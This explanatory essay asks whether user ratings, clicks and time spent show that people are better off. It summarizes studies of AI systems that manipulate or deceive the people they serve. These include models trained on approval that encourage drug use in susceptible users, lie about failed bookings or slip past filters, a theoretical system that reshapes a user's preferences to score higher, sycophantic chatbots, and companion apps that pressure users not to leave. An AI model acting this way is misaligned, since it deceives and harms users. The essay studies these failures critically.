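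The economist Amartya Sen cites a 1944 health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Sen writes, in a passage Deaton quotes, that a hungry, sick person can still score high on happiness after learning to "take pleasures in small mercies". Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in rural India who apparently felt no anger about their physical situation until a government program encouraged them to see it as unjust. A survey might have recorded lower satisfaction after the program, even though the women had begun to demand clean water.

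Deaton accepts Sen's argument but thinks researchers can test how far it applies to each measure. In Gallup's worldwide poll, the share of people who felt a lot of happiness yesterday is only weakly related to national income. Average positions on the ladder range from 3–4 in countries such as Togo to about 8 in Denmark, and their correlation with the logarithm of income per person is 0.83. People in poor countries may often feel happy, but most know their lives could be much better. If Deaton is right, lowered expectations are more of a problem for questions about feelings than for life evaluation.

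In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner argues that wellbeing is authentic happiness, which means being satisfied with one's life while informed about it and autonomous. A novelist whose AI assistant keeps praising her poor book fails the first condition if learning the truth would change how she feels about her life, but not if she would shrug and say she loves writing anyway. The second condition excludes satisfaction that rests on values someone else has instilled by manipulation or indoctrination.

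Hedonists hold instead that anyone who sincerely feels better is better off, including the novelist. A separate argument, about respect, is that experts who discount people's reports because those people have "adapted" can ignore the groups they mean to help. Elizabeth Barnes makes this objection in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). She argues that disabled people's satisfaction with their lives isn't evidence of a distorted preference just because others would hate to be in their position.

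Sumner's conditions avoid the worst of this problem because they leave the final judgment to the person. They also suggest that a company could check a gain by telling users what its assistant had been doing, for example that it praised nine out of ten drafts regardless of quality, and then asking about their lives again. If the gain disappeared, it had depended on users not knowing. The check works less well for autonomy, since an assistant that has changed someone's values may also have changed what they think of the change.

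### Systems that influence their own judges

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model, an AI system takes an action, the world changes, and a fixed reward function R scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each action can change θ as well as the world, and the reward function becomes R_θ, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times.

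In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each new one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, influencing Bob earns a total of

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

over H steps. The total is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 2,800 after thirty. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will therefore choose to change him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the system can permanently change a person from one state of mind to another. If the changed person can give a higher average score than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

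This limits the benefit of including next month's score, which discourages flattery if the people it harmed give lower ratings later. Bob gives higher ratings later, so each extra month counted makes changing him more attractive. Planning less far ahead isn't safe either. A system that optimizes only for the next click will keep choosing clickbait, which gets an immediate click but then lowers people's trust in the recommendations.

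Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which version of the person should do the judging, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgment the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to change the person, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | What the person wanted before the change counts for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
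| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help people develop further, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| The person at the next step only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One version that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
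| Every version the person could become, each compared with having no system | Doing nothing may again be the only option |

The disagreement matters for surveys because a survey taken after months of use records only what the person thinks by then. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned to maximize her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about health instead. When she made the request, Alice would have been horrified by the result, but she ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. If she now rated her satisfaction 9 out of 10, she would be answering honestly, and neither a larger sample nor a better-worded question would reveal the problem.

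Asking people at the start what they hope for would at least record the original Alice's view. But judging an assistant by those hopes would penalize it for helping someone outgrow a bad goal, as a good therapist might. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so developers should govern how they do it. Among other things, they want changes in people's values to be well-informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. These conditions closely resemble Sumner's and are sensible aims, but a company would still need a way to tell a reflective endorsement from one its product had produced.

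### What happened when satisfaction became a target

Satisfaction scores have long been a target for American hospitals. In October 2012, Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, began to hold back 1% of its basic payments to most hospitals and return the money according to their performance. The share later rose to 2%. At first, 30% of the performance score came from patients' answers to a survey about their stay. One question was how often staff had done everything they could to help with pain.

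Irene Papanicolas and colleagues (2017) found no evidence that the program had improved patients' experience. Doctors also worried that the pain questions encouraged hospitals to prescribe opioids, which were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. The government removed those questions from the payment formula starting in 2018, but maintained that no study had linked them to opioid prescribing. The case doesn't prove that the target caused the harm doctors feared.

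There is better evidence that a doctor can earn a high rating with the wrong treatment. Kathryn Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied 8,437 online consultations for respiratory infections, most of which antibiotics don't help. Patients gave five stars in 72.5% of consultations that ended without a prescription, 86.0% of those that ended with a drug other than an antibiotic and 90.9% of those that ended with an antibiotic. In a 2014 survey of 155 doctors by Aleksandra Zgierska and colleagues, 59% said their pay was linked to patient satisfaction. Almost half believed that pressure for better scores led to inappropriate care, including unnecessary antibiotics and opioids. These are opinions from a small group of volunteers, but they fit the ratings. Writing a prescription is also quicker than explaining to a sick person why they should go home and rest.

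The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer predicted similar trouble if governments tried to maximize national happiness. In *Happiness and Public Choice* (2010) and related work, they argue that a government judged by a happiness index would have reason to manipulate it. Citizens who knew that their answers affected policy could also answer strategically, for instance by exaggerating their misery to win more spending. Existing research couldn't rule this out, because it relied on surveys whose answers didn't affect policy. Frey and Stutzer would rather use happiness research to inform public debate and improve political institutions, and leave the decisions to citizens.

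One reply is that governments already face the same temptation with unemployment and inflation figures, and deal with it by giving the work to independent statistical offices that publish their methods. Strategic answers also seem unlikely to matter much in a national survey, because one person among thousands has almost no influence on the result and gains nothing from lying. These replies are fairly convincing where the statistical office really is independent. But a dishonest office would need to do very little. In Gallup's accident, moving a few questions shifted the average by more than almost any policy could, and the cause would have been hard to spot from the published averages alone.

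The replies are much weaker when a company trains an assistant on its own survey, because the company controls the survey and profits from a higher average. The assistant can also learn through training to ask when people tend to give higher ratings, without anyone at the company noticing.

### Which questions are hardest to move?

Answers to different questions can be influenced in different ways. Table entries marked "inference" are judgments based on how the question works. The other entries are based on the studies above, none of which involved an AI system trying to raise the answers.

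| Question | Mood when asked | Earlier questions | Wish to please | Scale use | Lowered expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do you feel right now? | Strong, since mood is what it measures (inference) | Likely (inference) | Likely (inference) | Likely (inference) | Likely (inference) |
| Did you feel happy or stressed yesterday? | Some, through memory (inference) | None found for happiness, small for stress | Likely (inference) | Some, since people differ on what counts as "a lot" (inference) | More than for life evaluation |
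| How is your life as a whole? | Disputed, probably modest | Large, about 0.6 points | Likely, but interview results are mixed | Clear between people, unknown for AI systems | Less than for feelings |
| How satisfied are you with your job or housing? | Mixed, and reversed for housing in one study | Small for standard of living | Likely (inference) | Likely (inference) | Likely (inference) |
| How many hours did you sleep last night? | Little (inference) | Little (inference) | Possible, by rounding up (inference) | None, since an hour is a fixed unit (inference) | Little (inference) |

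A change in who answers can distort the results in every row of the table. AI-written answers can too, because an AI system can make up answers about sleep as easily as answers about feelings.

The question about feelings right now is the easiest for an assistant to influence, because a pleasant reply changes the very thing it measures. The answer may still be entirely accurate, but about a moment the assistant has chosen. Asking about yesterday makes it harder for the assistant to choose a favorable moment, since yesterday includes hours when it wasn't there. A life evaluation is meant to cover much more of a person's life, and in Gallup's data it barely differs between weekdays and weekends, while feelings clearly improve at weekends. But people have to judge their whole life in a few seconds, which probably explains why the preceding question can affect their answer so much.

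Answers about specific facts are the hardest to move because they leave less room for interpretation, and researchers can sometimes check them. But they can still be far from accurate. Diane Lauderdale and colleagues (2008) compared people's reports of their sleep with recordings from a wrist sensor. People reported an average of 6.8 hours, while the sensor recorded 6, and the correlation between the two was only 0.47. People who slept 5 hours overstated their sleep by about 1.2 hours, compared with 0.4 hours for people who slept 7, so the reports understated sleep loss more among people who slept less.

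Facts also cover only a small part of wellbeing. A system rewarded for hours slept could recommend sleeping pills, or advise a new parent to let someone else get up for the baby every night. The parent would sleep more but might still feel that something worthwhile was missing.

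## What happens when an AI system is trained on users' approval?

AI companies collect approval ratings of individual replies, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers, but seldom ask users how they slept or how their lives are going. Using these ratings to measure wellbeing assumes that people benefit from the replies they like. They often do, but people also like flattery, and a model trained on ratings can learn to flatter them.

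### Why companies use ratings, and what ratings miss

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why user ratings attract developers. Ratings are free, so a company can keep training its model without paying annotators. Satisfied users also tend to use a product more, and a model can learn each user's tastes. Ratings are also predictable. When Han and colleagues compared ten versions of Meta's chatbot, their reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with how often users left hearts, so Meta could estimate how people would react before releasing a version.

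People usually rate a reply before they know its consequences. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study in which using AI made cancer specialists more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. If the specialists had rated the AI's help each day, their ratings would probably have reflected the time they saved but not their slow loss of skill.

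Ratings also leave out everyone except the user. If a chatbot helps someone write an angry message to her sister, the sister can't rate the message. Ratings miss flaws that users don't notice, too. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, presumably because users often can't tell either. The model sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, since people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot declines a request.

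### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Williams and colleagues ran an early controlled test, in four settings, of what a model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the model to produce more like those with especially good ratings and fewer like those with especially bad ones.

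| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Bookings | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on actions | The user trying something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
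| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training continued. The booking setting makes the most realistic assumptions about users. Anyone would be happier to hear that a flight is booked than that the system failed to book it, and users can't see the failure from inside the chat.

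The therapy setting requires users who reward the model for encouraging them to take drugs, and most real people wouldn't. So Williams and colleagues reran it with only 2% of users responding that way, while the other 98% preferred sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from the information it had about each user. It encouraged the susceptible 2% to take drugs and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy earns the highest ratings because each group gets the response it prefers.

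Averages are bad at revealing harm to a small share of users. If 2% of users ended up 3 points lower on a 0–10 life-satisfaction scale and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.06 points, a tenth of the shift that Gallup caused by asking about politics first.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behavior in the therapy-talk setting barely declined. The model did do better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better. The second remedy was to have another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but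 the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, a subtler tactic that the filter was worse at catching.

The experiment shows what training can do when ratings reward harm, but it doesn't measure how often real users' ratings reward harm. The researchers designed the simulated users to be easy to exploit, and they acknowledge that the set-up for advice on actions is unrealistic, but they argue that a small minority of exploitable users would be enough for training to produce harmful behavior. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

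More recent work shows that information about a user can make models more agreeable even without further training. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models messages from invented users who were seeking agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised the rate, so tailoring replies to the person doesn't fully explain the effect.

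### When real people give the ratings

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used real people to test models trained in this way. They built a shopping assistant that could see product details hidden from the customer. One version learned from ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation. If a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution and the store had none, this version might say that two of the three televisions had it. The other version learned from ratings that the simulated customer gave only after a language model had simulated what happened following the purchase.

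The researchers then had 200 people shop in an imaginary store with one version of the assistant or the other. Each person had a requirement to meet and rated the assistant twice, before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met it. The researchers also scored each result, giving −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price.

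| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 points, although one assistant left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with benefit for the assistant trained on outcomes, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. Both groups had the same kind of people answering the same kind of question, so the rating's validity depended on how the developer had trained the assistant. A company that finds that thumbs-up ratings track benefit to users for this year's model can't assume that they will for the next one.

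Conversations about people's lives, unlike shopping tasks, usually have no clear right answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to find real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, that might lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

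In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Conversations with signs that users had already acted against their values, for instance by sending an ex-partner a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it, got a much lower share than average. But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still got a higher share than average, probably because most of those users hadn't realized the belief was false.

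This evidence is observational, so Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a better reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. But the evidence fits the shopping experiment, in which ratings fell once people found out what the advice had cost them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to ChatGPT is the best-known case of users' approval misleading a company. OpenAI said the new version of its GPT-4o model was flattering people and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

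The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several checks before the release missed the problem. Results on OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behavior were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test results also looked good, but they came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test partly checked the new model against the same kind of signal that had trained it. A measure that hadn't been used in training would have been more informative. The closest thing OpenAI had was the opinion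 of some expert testers, but it overruled their doubts because users liked the update.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night, the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the fuller account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people later regret, but not flattery that changes what they want from an assistant.

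OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much the ratings contributed. Meta's experiment with heart emojis is clearer evidence because only the weight on hearts varied. A model trained on expert annotators' preferences scored the version with the most weight on hearts 16% lower on helpfulness than the version with none. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without them and had a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people can easily mistake a cheerful tone for help.

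### Praise for the wrong advice

A low helpfulness score isn't evidence of harm to people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both how people rated flattering advice and how it affected their judgment.

The researchers first tested how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, which included forging a former supervisor's signature.

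The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their actions.

After a sycophantic reply, participants were 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The effects were smallest in the chats about participants' own conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

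Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In the live chats, sycophancy raised the quality rating by about half a point on a seven-point scale and lowered willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. A developer choosing between the two chatbots by rating would have picked the one that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

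Asking users more questions of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the problem. Users' ratings of quality and trust rose along with their intention to return, so a company that checked any one of these measures against the other two would have been reassured. All three record a user's opinion of the assistant just after talking to it, and Campbell and Fiske warned that measures can agree because they share a method. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

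Ratings of advice can also change without a change in its influence. In the second experiment, some people learned that their reply came from an AI system, while others were told that a person had written it. People who thought the reply came from AI rated it lower for quality and trust, but it influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much. A company that saw those ratings might wrongly conclude that its users were discounting the advice.

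The experiments measured participants' intentions immediately after a single exchange, so they don't show that sycophancy lowered anyone's wellbeing. Longer studies are needed to learn whether relationships suffered.

Some people in the live chats may also have been right not to apologize. And because the study compared endorsement only with criticism, the results can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of being criticized. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Even with these limits, the ratings still look unreliable, because in the imagined conflicts, where outside judges agreed on who was at fault, people gave higher marks to the reply that contradicted the judges.

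### Do people's preferences cause the flattery?

People may like flattery less than these results suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between AI responses, and scored how strongly each response agreed with the user. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

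Who gives the ratings, and how, also seems to matter. When users made a moral claim that the researchers' AI grader judged invalid, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote for the response they prefer. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study their differing values. So people don't always reward a model for endorsing bad behavior, but a company that trains on thumbs-ups from its own users is probably closer to Chatbot Arena than to Community Alignment.

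Another reply is that models are sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models at each stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce the responses people prefer. After the second stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

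*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of training depends on the kind of sycophancy. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted toward an answer the user suggested in the question, but they mostly stuck to their own answer when the user simply objected to it. Models that had gone through the later training stages gave in to these objections more often.

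These studies suggest that ratings aren't the only cause of sycophancy. They don't show that ratings measure benefit well, because optimizing a good measure would reduce sycophancy whatever its cause. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They had Claude write up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, then used the reward model to choose the best. Choosing from more responses barely changed the share of chosen responses that encouraged such deference. The reward model did less damage than raw thumbs-ups might, but it didn't solve the problem.

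### When approval is a good guide

The strongest defense of ratings is that they work well when people can check what they got. Anderson and colleagues point out that training on preferences has succeeded where users can judge a reply at once, for example by seeing whether it followed their instructions or whether the code runs. OpenAI likewise says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the shopping experiment, people lowered their ratings sharply once they learned they had bought the wrong thing.

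Some people also notice flattery without being shown its results. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who felt manipulated by it and began using AI only for practical tasks. This is good for them but can make the ratings less reliable, because ratings of personal conversations then increasingly come from people who enjoy the flattery or haven't noticed it.

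A company can make ratings more informative by asking for them later, after the code has run or the television has arrived. This is harder with personal advice. Someone who took an assistant's advice not to apologize to a friend may never find out that an apology would have saved the friendship, and may still think a year later that the assistant was right.

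## Do clicks, time spent and return visits show that people are better off?

People can sincerely praise advice that harms them, so a company might prefer to ignore what users say and watch what they do. Economists call this approach revealed preference. It presumes that someone who chose one option when others were available wanted that option more.

### The case for watching what people do

Spending an evening on an app is stronger evidence that someone values it than a five-star rating, because the user gives up other ways to spend that time, while a rating takes almost no effort. People also tend to know their own interests better than researchers do, and a researcher who thinks other people waste their time on soap operas may just be applying their own taste. Behavioral data also cover everyone who uses a product, including those who never answer surveys.

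*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop of researchers and staff from seven large platforms. Several participants said that users nearly always answer 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Their behavior varies much more. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed instead of one ranked largely by predicted engagement. Over the next three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

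Defenders of behavioral measures can argue that people eventually abandon a product that harms them, even if not every click is a benefit. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes a Facebook employee who made this argument in a training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

There is some evidence that people's long-term use of a platform is a better sign of benefit than what they click on in a given week. Facebook once switched off some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months.

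### Chips or salad?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host assumes the guest loves chips and so refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have wanted the refill.

In their model, a social media user reads one post after another and has both impulsive and considered preferences. By the considered preferences, each post is worth v until the user has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that the user still wants more. To read a post, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. Each post also has a probability p of triggering the impulsive preferences, in which case the user goes straight on to the next post without considering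 whether to stop.

The user therefore reads an average of 1/(1 − q) posts that are worth having, with a net gain of v − W each. After that, the impulsive side reads an average of p/(1 − p) more, at a cost of W each. This gives

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1, and compare two feeds.

| Feed | p | q | Posts the user wanted | Posts read | Benefit |
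|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Chips | 0.8 | 1/2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

A company that records only session length can't tell these feeds apart. It may also mistake a falling benefit for progress. If q stays at 1/2 and the company's changes gradually raise p from 0 to 0.8, sessions grow from two posts to six while the benefit falls from 4 to 0. If p rises any further, visits do more harm than good and the user quits, even though session length had risen until then.

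Return visits are a better measure in this model, because the user's considered side decides whether to open the app and can foresee how the visit will go. A user who returns therefore expects to be no worse off for it, but may still gain nothing, like the chips user. Real people are worse at foreseeing how a visit will go, and a notification or a friend's link can draw them in before they have thought about it.

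The benefit also depends on the user's alternatives. Suppose the chips user loses touch with friends, so that W falls from 1 to 0.5. The same six posts now have a benefit of 3 instead of 0, and the user has more reason to return, but only because the rest of the user's life has got worse. This is especially worrying for a companion app, which might itself be the reason its user sees less of friends.

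Longer use can be a bad sign even when people haven't lost self-control. A series of ten instructional videos can keep people watching longer than one good video that answers their question. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing session length is nearly ideal for users if no content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it is about equally valuable. It is hard to know whether a product meets those conditions.

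They suggest several ways to tell whether a product is more like chips or salad. A company can ask people how long they meant to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. It can insert a suggested break, since people using a chips-like product will often leave then, while people using a salad-like one will mostly carry on. It can also track the number of visitors along with time spent. If sessions get longer while fewer people come, the product is probably becoming more like chips.

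### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". Research at the time suggested that using social media to interact with people you care about could be good for wellbeing, while passive scrolling could be bad for it. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Internal documents reported by Hagey and Horwitz show that the company had another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

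Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, reconstructs how Facebook turned this idea into a ranking system:

1. It took meaningful interactions as a proxy for wellbeing.
2. It asked a panel of thousands of people what had been most meaningful to them.
3. It used the answers to train a model that predicted which posts would lead to meaningful interactions.
4. It moved posts with high predictions up the feed.

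Facebook measured success with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction earned five and a significant comment earned 30, with adjustments for how the people involved knew each other.

Each step moved the target further from wellbeing. Models that predict survey answers about individual posts can be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and people's real answers. Comments are also ambiguous, because people write them to congratulate a cousin on a new baby but also when they are furious. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race.

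Publishers and politicians soon adapted. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that it had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80% because of the new ranking. Before the change, posts with more comments may really have been more meaningful, but the new ranking gave people a reason to write posts that drew comments without being meaningful.

The results were mixed. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. A related change to video cut it by about 50 million hours a day, or 5%. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. People found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had dropped.

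According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people about their general wellbeing in 2018 and found no difference between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In another comparison, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook rose by 0.5%.

The simplest reading is that the change had little effect on wellbeing. Changes to ranking typically shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months, and a study needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. But the comparison would also have missed any harm that reached both groups equally. For example, if a party posts more attacks because of the new ranking, people who still have the old ranking see some of those attacks too.

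Once Facebook had a measure of meaningful interactions, it was reluctant to let it fall. In 2020, staff proposed ending the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, which often carried false or divisive content. Facebook had already done this for political and health content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but said the company wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced meaningful interactions, as Facebook measured them. In 2021, Facebook began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. A spokesman said that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the Polish party changed its posts.

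### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

Facebook's system combined survey answers with behavior, so a cleaner test is to ask people about individual posts and compare their answers with what an engagement-based feed shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked the person, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

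People wanted the tweets Twitter had chosen slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the political tweets it had chosen less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's choices also expressed considerably more anger. Earlier experiments had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on Twitter, so the extra time was a poor guide to what they wanted from political content.

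The researchers then simulated a feed from the ten tweets each person said they wanted most. It was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side, and it contained about as much hostility toward that side as Twitter's feed did. Choosing the less hostile tweet when two were equally wanted largely fixed this. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so it can't show what a full feed built this way would be like.

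More recent studies also find a gap between engagement and stated preferences, but they show that it is hard to act on. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their rankings resembled an engagement-maximizing feed even less than random rankings did. Unlike in the Twitter simulation, their feeds didn't show them less from the other political side.

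*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an attempt to learn people's feed preferences by interviewing them. Participants added preferences they hadn't thought to write down and approved the resulting description, but they didn't prefer the feed built from it to one built from their own written instructions. The interview seems to have captured what people wanted but not which preferences mattered most. For example, a person may want local news, chess and fewer celebrities, and still be annoyed by a feed that gives all three equal weight.

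The largest recent experiment ranked posts by their likely benefit to society instead of by users' preferences. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The five new rankings promoted content such as constructive posts and credible news. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Across the three platforms, people rated their experiences slightly worse (by 0.038 standard deviations), and their wellbeing didn't measurably change.

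Judging by time spent would therefore have led to different conclusions about the same rankings on different platforms. The rise on X also suggests that X's own ranking wasn't maximizing time spent, so a company can't assume that every improvement for society will reduce it. These experiments show that people would choose a different feed, but not that replacing engagement with a better target makes their lives go better.

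### Staying because the app won't say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, can lengthen a session by simpler means than ranking posts. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model chat briefly with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. The audit doesn't show whether the companies trained their chatbots to do this. The chatbots may do it partly because they learned from fiction in which characters beg someone to stay.

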